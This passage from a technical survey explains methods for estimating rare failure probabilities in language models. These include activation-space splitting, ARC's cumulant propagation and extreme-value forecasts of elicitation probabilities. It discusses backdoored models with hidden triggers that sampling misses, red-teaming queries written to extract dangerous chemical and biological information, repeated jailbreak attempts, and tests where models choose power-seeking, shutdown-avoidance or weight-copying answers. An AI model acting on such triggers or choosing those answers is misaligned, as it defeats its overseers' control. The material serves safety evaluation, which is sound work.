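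The user chooses α according to which errors matter more. At α = 1.5, the loss is the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high. Larger values penalize underestimates more, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods and values from 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where false alarms are more acceptable. An optional setting gives rarer targets extra weight.

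The loss still needs reference values for scoring, but it doesn't use them to improve the estimates. The penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε, so the size of an input search's score means little by itself.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It applies the splitting algorithm to activations instead of inputs, which avoids the difficulty of making small changes to text.

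GA-AMLS first fits a distribution to 65,536 whitened activations. It treats the coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. With the chosen five degrees of freedom, a coordinate exceeds 5 about once in 500 draws, compared with once in 3.5 million for a standard normal variable.

The score of an activation is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target becomes the top output when the score reaches zero. About 40% of the 2,000 particles survive each level, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes 23 levels, and each particle makes 900 small moves per level. The gradient in the method's name is the gradient of the fitted distribution. It steers the moves toward typical activations, while only the rising levels push the particles toward the target.

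Each move requires only the model's final step, but 23 levels still need about 41 million evaluations of that step. GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target and 3 to 7 times as long as the input searches. It also used more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS's forward passes. The same amount of arithmetic would be enough for roughly eight million direct samples, which could measure a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within about 11% but would be useless at 10⁻⁹. The benchmark's limit on model runs therefore doesn't give the methods equal compute.

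### A ranking that depends on the cost of underestimates

Parulekar and Liu scored GA-AMLS, QLD and the two input searches on the same benchmark. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

| Loss | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (α = 1.5) | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
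| Underestimates cost more (α = 2) | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has the lowest symmetric loss, although its lead over QLD on the 2-layer model is negligible. When underestimates are penalized more than overestimates, QLD has the lowest loss on all three models, because it usually overestimates.

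The input searches ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but last in Parulekar and Liu's. Without calibration, their estimates of zero count as severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD that had made it reject some valid solutions, which improved its results. Because both the scoring and the code changed, comparing the two rankings doesn't show how much each change affected them.

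QLD's upward bias does not reliably prevent large underestimates. At α = 2, an estimate 10,000 times too high has a loss of only about 8, so QLD's average losses of 857 and 2,017 must come from underestimates. Most of the 2,017 comes from the hexadecimal inputs, where QLD's average loss was 14,600. A single estimate of zero for a target near 10⁻⁶ would be enough to produce that average.

The symmetric losses are easier to interpret when converted to error factors. If every estimate were wrong by the same factor m, the loss would be about 2(√m + 1/√m − 2). GA-AMLS's best average loss, 17, corresponds to a factor of about 110, and QLD's 67 corresponds to about 1,300. A few very bad estimates dominate these averages, so many individual estimates are much better. But answering 10⁻⁷ for every target would give a loss of only about 5, if the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Choosing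 that answer requires knowing the benchmark's range, which none of the methods did. The comparison still shows that their raw estimates are not yet accurate enough to rely on individually.

The uncertain reference values also affect the ranking. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD on the symmetric loss. Its advantage is clearest for rare targets, and QLD did better on the 2-layer and 4-layer models for targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

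### Errors from the fitted distribution

GA-AMLS replaces QLD's assumption about two parts with an assumption about all 512 coordinates, and some of its estimates are far too low as a result. Parulekar and Liu tested different distributions on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs to the 2-layer model. They counted estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Distribution of each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
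|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (most extreme values) | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (standard setting) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

The choice made much less difference for two other input distributions. The 8% is one target out of only 12, and that error disappeared when Parulekar and Liu used a version of the Student-t distribution in which extreme values tend to occur together. This suggests that the independence assumption contributed to the error.

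Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal such errors. In a test with five runs per target, variation between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. The runs gave similar results because they all used the same fitted distribution, even when it was wrong.

Parulekar and Liu chose the distribution by testing it on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which direct sampling can measure. A tester could run the same check on a real model to see whether the distribution fits moderately rare events. The fit could still fail for rarer events, as it did for some of the hexadecimal targets.

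### Faster input searches

MHIS needs a full run of the model and a gradient calculation for every proposed change, including the many it rejects. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues discard poor proposals before running the model, using a gradient-based test that needs little compute.

This is an established technique called delayed acceptance. *Adaptive, delayed-acceptance MCMC for targets with expensive likelihoods* (2015) describes its two stages. A proposal first has to pass a test based on an approximation that is quick to compute. The program performs the slower, full calculation and a second test only for proposals that pass the first. The second test has to correct for the errors of the first, or the walk would settle on the wrong distribution. With this correction, the walk accepts fewer proposals than it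 would with the full test alone. *Accelerating Metropolis-Hastings algorithms by Delayed Acceptance* (2015) warns that the method saves computation only if the approximation is good enough.

Cao and colleagues' version of MHIS took 16.4% less time on the 1-layer model, with comparable accuracy, and also saved time on the 2-layer and 4-layer models. On GPT-2, a larger model, the estimates from both their version and the original were far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that 2¹⁶ model calls are too few for the walk to reach the rare events, a problem that saving a sixth of the running time would not solve.

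ARC points out that ITGIS and MHIS are fairly simple and that more advanced samplers might have done better. Wu and Hilton didn't test any because they were more interested in activation extrapolation, so the benchmark may understate what input searches can achieve.

### Estimating without an example of failure

ARC's main argument for activation methods is that some failures, like the one in the SHA-256 example, may be too hard for any search to find. The benchmark does not test the methods on such failures. Every target had appeared at least five times in the reference sample, so sampling could find the rare inputs that produce it.

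QLD and GA-AMLS would also probably miss a hidden failure. Suppose a backdoor responds to one input in a million by activating a part of the network that is otherwise silent. There is a 94% chance that 65,536 random inputs never trigger it. In that case, the fitted distribution would not reflect the backdoor, and the estimate would describe only how often ordinary variation produces the same output. Activation methods don't need an example of the failure, but the ordinary activations must contain some information about what causes it.

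The fitted distribution can also include combinations of activations that no actual text produces. If some of these cause the event, they add to the estimate even though they can never lead to a real failure. Input searches don't have this problem, because any failure they find comes from a real input that a tester can run again.

It is safer to use activations only to guide the sampling, not to determine the estimate, as Liu and colleagues do in Weighted Ensemble. A misleading signal then cannot bias the estimate, but the method still has to produce failures, which extrapolation is meant to avoid.

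Activation extrapolation has two practical advantages. GLD and QLD need only samples of the input, so a tester could apply them to logged requests without knowing how probable each request was, whereas ITGIS works only when the input tokens are independent. A tester can also record the activations once and reuse them for every target. QLD then takes about a second per target.

These advantages are harder to use for realistic failures. When the event is a single next token, the final layer shows exactly which activations cause it. But when the event is a judge finding a 500-token reply harmful, the activations at the first token don't determine the outcome, and nobody can write down the region of activations that leads to a harmful reply. ARC also notes that a developer worried about one token could block it with a filter.

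The evidence so far comes from models with at most four layers and inputs made of independent tokens. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their fitted distribution remains adequate for modern models. A larger model could have more complicated dependencies between activations, and checking its estimates near 10⁻⁹ would require billions of runs.

ARC sees QLD as an early proof of concept and hopes for more accurate methods that model the activations layer by layer. These methods could use the weights to work out how each layer transforms the distribution of its inputs, instead of fitting a curve to samples from the last layer. They might then account for a mechanism that no sampled input had triggered.

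## Estimating probabilities from the weights without sampling

A mechanistic estimate is calculated from the model's weights and a mathematical description of its inputs. Unlike the activation methods in the previous section, it does not depend on sampled activations. In 2026, researchers at ARC showed that this approach can beat direct sampling for simple networks with random weights. They have not yet extended it to trained language models.

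### Deduction without proof

Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces a value from the network's structure, while sampling infers it from observed outputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function of n random bits. A simple analysis suggests that the function's average output is 0, but it returns 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis suggests that the untested inputs behave like those 100. If the function always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate will be wrong until someone explains why it does.

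Proving the exact value of a probability is usually infeasible for a large network. Where a mechanistic estimator has no proof, it uses default assumptions, such as treating two events as independent unless there is a known connection between them. Suppose a circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each condition is true a quarter of the time, so assuming independence gives 1/16. The correct value is 1/8, because both conditions include x₂.

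A valid independence assumption can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. In another of ARC's examples, an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. If the structure of the model and its inputs makes the conditions independent, the failure probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one failure by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

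If the conditions are correlated, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three conditions true. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, although the trigger raises each condition's probability by only 0.1%. Three million runs would almost certainly not include the trigger. In the worst case, the three conditions always occur together and the failure probability is 10⁻⁶. The estimate's reliability therefore depends on the evidence for independence, which has to come from analyzing the network.

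### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation that would let a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as direct sampling in the same computing time. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. The explanation would be a formal description of the network's structure for an algorithm to use. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

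The first version of the principle was trivial to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC fixed this by splitting the input into a context c and a random remainder x. The estimator must give the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. If the context has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, too many for a short explanation to include an answer for each.

Write θ for the network's weights, M(c, x) for its output and π for the explanation. The principle says that for every network architecture there is a mechanistic estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every number of samples N,

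average over c of [G − E(M(c, x))]² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of Var(M(c, x)).

Here E and Var are the mean and variance over x, and G may take at most a constant factor longer than N runs of the network. The right-hand side is the mean squared error of direct sampling with N runs. The principle requires accuracy only on average over contexts because a context could encode an arbitrary program, and an explanation written in advance could not cover every program.

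A short explanation is useful only if it can be found, so the "train and explain" version adds an algorithm that tracks the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it. This algorithm takes at most a constant factor longer than training. If it took exactly as long, it would double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. The accuracy guarantee is an average over possible training runs. It also depends on the explaining algorithm working correctly, because the estimator does not have to check the explanation.

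ARC supports the principle with an argument about a circuit that takes 100 random bits. A simple analysis predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, the circuit must have a structure that explains it, such as two parts that depend on the same bits, and an explanation could describe that structure.

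Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to produce a 1. The explanation only needs to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. If there is time to check only 512, the estimator can assume that half of the rest produce a 1. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general, although it expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

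### Objections to the principle

The principle would be surprising if true. For example, it would imply that an algorithm could estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games between them.

Even so, the principle guarantees little about rare failures. If the failure probability is p, an estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of p², while the principle allows p(1 − p)/N. This estimator therefore satisfies the principle whenever p is below about 1/N. A useful estimate of a one-in-a-billion failure has to be far more accurate than the principle requires, so the case for mechanistic estimates of rare failures depends on ARC's further expectation about trained networks.

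Direct sampling is also a weak baseline, since importance sampling and splitting can be thousands of times more efficient. The principle doesn't clearly cover these methods. An importance sampling program turns random numbers into an estimate, so we could treat the program as the network and apply the principle to it. But this would require a single estimator that works for programs of every size, and the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture.

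Another objection is that the gain comes from knowing the structure, not from avoiding randomness. A tester who knows the structure could still sample, for example by using a calculated distribution of activations to build a proposal for importance sampling.

The evidence for the principle so far comes from random problems, which have no learned structure to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several of these, including the chance that every output of a random one-layer network is positive. Its algorithms build up the answer in steps, simplifying the intermediate result after each step to keep the calculation manageable. They roughly match or beat direct sampling on every problem except estimating the permanent of a matrix, where they do worse.

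### Cumulant propagation through one layer

ARC's method for neural networks is cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. It describes the distribution of activations with statistics called cumulants, which it propagates from each layer to the next. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure skewness and three-way dependence. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they describe how far the activations' distribution is from normal.

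*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each resulting number. The most common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

**The matrix.** If the activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives a mean of Wμ and a covariance of WΣWᵀ. This step is exact. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a layer compute

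z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = x₁.

Both results have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

The method treats z₁ and z₂ as normally distributed, which is correct in this first layer. After the ReLU, each has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a variance of 0.341. To approximate the new covariance, the method multiplies the old one by each number's chance of being positive, which gives 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. The exact value is 0.180. This approximation is much more accurate in a wide network, where the correlation between two activations is usually small. At a width of 256, a typical correlation is about 0.06 and the error in the covariance is about 2%.

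Suppose the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first and applies another ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. Treating the difference as normal gives an estimated mean of 0.246 after the ReLU, but the true mean is 0.178. Even with the exact covariance, the estimate would be 0.227, so most of the error arises because the difference is not normal. It is exactly zero 35% of the time, when both activations are zero. A unit in a wide layer adds up hundreds of activations, which brings the sum much closer to normal.

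**Higher-order corrections.** The remaining departure from normality matters most for rare events. For a quantity with mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant κ, the first correction to the chance of exceeding t is

P(Z > t) ≈ 1 − Φ(t) + (κ/6)(t² − 1)φ(t),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. With t = 5, the normal approximation gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A slight skew of κ = 0.1 raises the estimate to 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, about three times as high. With κ = −0.1, the formula gives −3.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is impossible for a probability. Far enough into the tail, a few corrections are no longer enough.

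Each additional order of cumulants makes the estimate more accurate in a wide enough network but takes more computation. At a width of 256, each layer has about 17 million (256³) third-order entries and 4.3 billion (256⁴) fourth-order entries. Many are duplicates, because reordering the activations doesn't change a cumulant. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest-order cumulants that, in a wide enough network, divides the running time by roughly the network's width.

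Cumulants in which the same activation appears more than once need special treatment. An activation's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, while its covariances with other activations do. The method therefore calculates variances more exactly than covariances and, when the highest order is odd, tracks one more number that summarizes the next order. Without these two changes, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

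### What Wu and colleagues proved

Running N random inputs through a network of width n takes time proportional to Nn². Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm achieves the same order of error in the same order of time. If the required precision corresponds to at least about n² samples, the compressed version takes time proportional to only Nn.

The theorems rely on several conditions:

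- The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n.
- The inputs are independent normal numbers.
- The depth stays fixed while the width grows.
- The function applied to each activation is a polynomial.
- The permitted error shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The proofs don't cover the ReLU, which is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended to it. The guarantee also holds only on average over random networks, so the method could still make large errors on a few of them, and it doesn't specify how wide a network must be before the method outperforms sampling.

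The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 activations wide and reference values computed from 17 billion random inputs. The compressed algorithms were about 1,000 times as efficient as direct sampling with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulants used. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by eight for K = 3, while sampling's error would stay the same.

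These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the current implementation often loses to sampling because much of its code is inefficient.

### Rare events in random networks

To test the method on small probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in the four-layer network with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They used third-order cumulants, which took about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples.

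For probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times below 1/5,695, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. Direct sampling with the same compute would have a relative error of about 1,000%, and would need more than six million samples to reach 30%. Cumulant propagation remained more accurate than the other methods down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695. At still lower probabilities, no method was much more accurate than always estimating zero.

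Two of the competing methods estimated cumulants from samples and then extrapolated to the threshold. One used only means and variances, much like Gaussian Logit Difference, and did worse than the other, which also used third-order cumulants. Calculating the third-order cumulants from the weights did better than both. Calculating only the means and variances from the weights was little better than sampling them, so most of the gain came from measuring the departure from normality more accurately.

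Cumulant propagation goes further than Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which recombines sampled activations, because it never runs the network. But the event has no practical meaning, and probabilities near 10⁻⁶ would be easy to measure directly in such a small network.

### The white-box estimation challenge

Estimating without sampling is still difficult for deep networks, even when their weights are random. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows". To find better methods, it started a contest in 2026 with the machine-learning competition company AIcrowd. Contestants estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget. They may use sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

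Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 32 layers of width 256 and a budget equivalent to about 65,000 direct samples. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For example, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes an entry that runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs. Its reported score was 4.2 times better than the direct sampling reference. However, the participant jamesrahenry warns in *A technique census of Phase 1* that published entries are a heavily selected sample, since contestants competing on score have little reason to reveal their methods.

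The organizers then changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduces the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling. But by the operation counts in their paper, the compressed third-order algorithm would need about four times the Phase 2 compute budget, so contestants have to find a version that needs less compute. Submissions close on October 17, 2026. A win for a cumulant method would show progress on deeper networks, but the contest does not test methods on trained networks or rare events.

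### From random to trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the research program to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network has random weights before training. The missing inductive step is a way to update the estimator as training changes the weights.

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only low orders would miss them. Hilton's example of a hidden failure is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If several input features must occur together to trigger the change, the means and pairwise covariances of the activations may contain almost no sign of it. But tracking every high-order cumulant would require an infeasible amount of computation.

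ARC suspects that the estimator could work if it were given advice, updated after each training step, about which cumulants to track. The advice might be a more structured random distribution that the trained weights could plausibly have come from. ARC has not worked out how to produce this advice.

ARC's early work on trained weights studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for this network. Its alternative was to supply detailed information about the trained function as advice and use this to calculate the cumulants of the final output. The calculation involves an infinite sum, which ARC could approximate by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a tiny network, which performed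 slightly worse than one trained in the ordinary way, possibly because the method is reliable only for random weights.

Transformers add further difficulties. In 2025, ARC listed even transformers with random weights as an open problem. It also expects recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder than MLPs. A language model similarly reuses its weights for every new token in a reply.

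Finally, the calculation needs a mathematical description of the input distribution, and nobody has one for the text users write. ARC suggests using a second network that turns random noise into realistic inputs and treating the two networks as one. For a chatbot, the second network would be another trained language model. If the judge is also a language model, the estimator would have to analyze three trained networks.

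## Extrapolating from a small evaluation to many queries

A model may handle a million queries after a test of only 1,000, and the most dangerous of the million will probably be worse than any query in the test. The formula that Angell and colleagues use for new requests can't forecast beyond the highest elicitation probability observed. To extrapolate further, the tester measures how fast the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows, and assumes that the trend continues.

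### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many random values, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Mₙ tends to rise with n, so the theory rescales it by subtracting a number bₙ and dividing by a positive number aₙ. If some choice of these numbers makes the distribution of the rescaled maximum settle on a fixed shape that is not a single point, the shape must belong to one of three families:

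- Gumbel, for tails that fall off roughly exponentially. Normal and exponential distributions are the common examples, according to *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016).
- Fréchet, for heavier tails that fall off like a power of the value.
- Weibull, for certain distributions with an upper limit, such as a number spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The same theory describes the values above a high threshold u. The chance that such a value exceeds u by more than y is approximately

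(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ corresponds to Fréchet and a negative one to Weibull. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which corresponds to Gumbel.

*Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, a paper on atmospheric jets, points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit exists. For example, the number of heads before the first tail has no limiting shape, because its maximum can only be a whole number, and the gaps between whole numbers never become small compared with the maximum's spread. However, most well-known distributions do have a limit, according to the review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026).

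The tester still has to work out which shape applies, and can check it only where there are data. Suppose σ = 1 and 100 test results lie above the threshold. The table shows how many of them should exceed the threshold by more than 2, and how often a value should exceed it by more than 10.

| Shape ξ | Expected number exceeding by 2, out of 100 | Chance of exceeding by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8 | 0 |
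| 0 | 14 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 in 243 |

The standard error of an estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n values above the threshold. With 100 values and a true ξ of 0, the standard error is 0.1, so an estimate anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2 would be unsurprising. The tester therefore couldn't reliably tell whether the more extreme event is impossible or fairly common.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) found errors of this kind in toxicity scores for text from open language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 scores above the threshold, the estimate of ξ for one model was 0.69, and it was 0.97 after Zhou added noise to the model's inputs. Both fits passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference between the two estimates shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

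The larger sample still gave misleading estimates of the tail's shape, because the scores could not exceed 1 and highly toxic replies piled up just below that limit. The shape estimates for four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which suggests very heavy tails. When Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale and raised the threshold, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. Elicitation probabilities also lie between 0 and 1, so forecasting their highest values requires a suitable scale too.

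### Deriving the forecast

Jones and colleagues test m queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries, where n is much larger than m. Here p is the elicitation probability of one query.

1. Convert each p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score increases with p and has no upper or lower limit.
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, so that ln S(ψ) = aψ + b for large ψ, with a negative.
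3. Estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, these cover the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%.
4. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −ln n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

5. Convert Q(n) back into a probability, e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

The paper's formula has ln n − b, but this derivation gives ln n + b. The printed formula does not follow from the equation before it.

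Combining the last two steps gives a power law for the logarithm of the probability:

−ln p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Suppose the top-1% value is 10⁻⁶ and the top-0.1% value is 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in n then changes log₁₀ p from −6 to −4, dividing it by 1.5. The forecast divides log₁₀ p by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in n.

| Share of queries above the value | log₁₀ p | p |
|---|---|---|
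| 1% | −6 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | −4 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01% | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | −1.78 | 1.7% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw nothing above 10⁻⁴ would therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one with an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. In this example, a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. The printed formula would give 99.6% instead, and it would put the top-0.1% value at 99%, although the test measured it at 10⁻⁴. The published forecasts are much more accurate than this formula would produce, so the mistake is probably only in the printed equation.

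### What the straight line assumes

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with the training of language models, where the log of the model's error falls roughly linearly with the log of computing power. Trying more queries resembles using more computing power to search for the worst one. The analogy makes a linear relationship plausible here too, but doesn't prove it.

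The line may bend even if the scores belong to the Gumbel family. The normal distribution belongs to that family, but its tail gets steadily steeper on this kind of plot. A normal distribution that matches the two measured values in the example gives 0.7% for the top 0.001%, compared with 1.7% from the straight line. For the top one in a billion, the normal distribution gives 14% and the straight line gives 45%.

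The slope is also uncertain. It comes from only ten values, so its relative error is at least about a third (1/√10). Even if the top-0.1% value in the example were exactly right, an error of up to a third in the probability's power-law exponent could put the forecast for 100,000 queries anywhere from 0.5% to 4.4%.

Finally, the line has no upper limit below a probability of 1, so a large enough n gives a forecast close to 1 whatever the test finds. If a safeguard kept every elicitation probability below 1%, the forecast would eventually exceed that limit, unless the ten highest scores had already begun to level off.

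### Tests on harmful instructions

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract the answer. They measured three proxies for a harmful reply:

- the probability that the model gives one specific sentence containing the harmful information
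- the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it
- the share of sampled replies that contain the key word anywhere

The model's token probabilities give the first two without sampling, which made it possible to measure very small values. However, a model can give the same information in many other sentences. The key-word probability also applies when an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply.

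The main test used the specific sentence and four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, before it was trained as an assistant. It used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, a log-normal method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, not only the highest.

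| | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the evaluation from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error of forecasts to 10,000 queries from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

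They describe a method as unbiased if its forecasts are too low half the time, so a rate of 34% is already a sign that these forecasts tend to be high. The tendency is stronger than that comparison implies, because even a perfect forecast would be too low 63% of the time. The method forecasts the value that one query in n exceeds, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it. Overestimates are the safer error here, but a developer who relied on them might unnecessarily delay or restrict a model.

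The method did better than the log-normal method at forecasting how many queries have a key-word probability above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, when such queries were too rare for the evaluation to measure. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal method. For the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries produces the specific sentence, its error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, and the log-normal method's was 2.5.

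A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used 100 or 500 sampled replies per query. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities that this many samples can measure are much larger, which limits how large the error can be. When the highest value was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above 0.5 among the later queries, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

### Power-seeking answers and red teaming

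The same method can forecast how a model behaves under instructions from different developers. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. They combined these with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer.

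The forecasts of the highest such probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

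Red teamers can use such forecasts to decide how to divide a budget. In another experiment, they could generate queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or generate 10 to 100 times fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecast correctly predicted which model would find the more dangerous query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated, as would happen if the true tail bent downward like that of a normal distribution.

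The largest extrapolation in the main test was from 100 queries to 90,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has tested it at that scale. They leave cases where the kinds of queries change for later work.

### Repeated attempts at the same queries

An attacker can also retry a fixed set of queries until each one succeeds. Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that the average success rate of such attacks follows a power law in the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this odd. If each attempt at a query succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k.

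The power law arises from averaging over queries with different values of p. If every query has p = 0.1, the share that has not yet succeeded is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Queries with high p tend to succeed early, so those that remain after k attempts mostly have p below about 1/k. Reducing the remaining share tenfold then takes ten times as many attempts.

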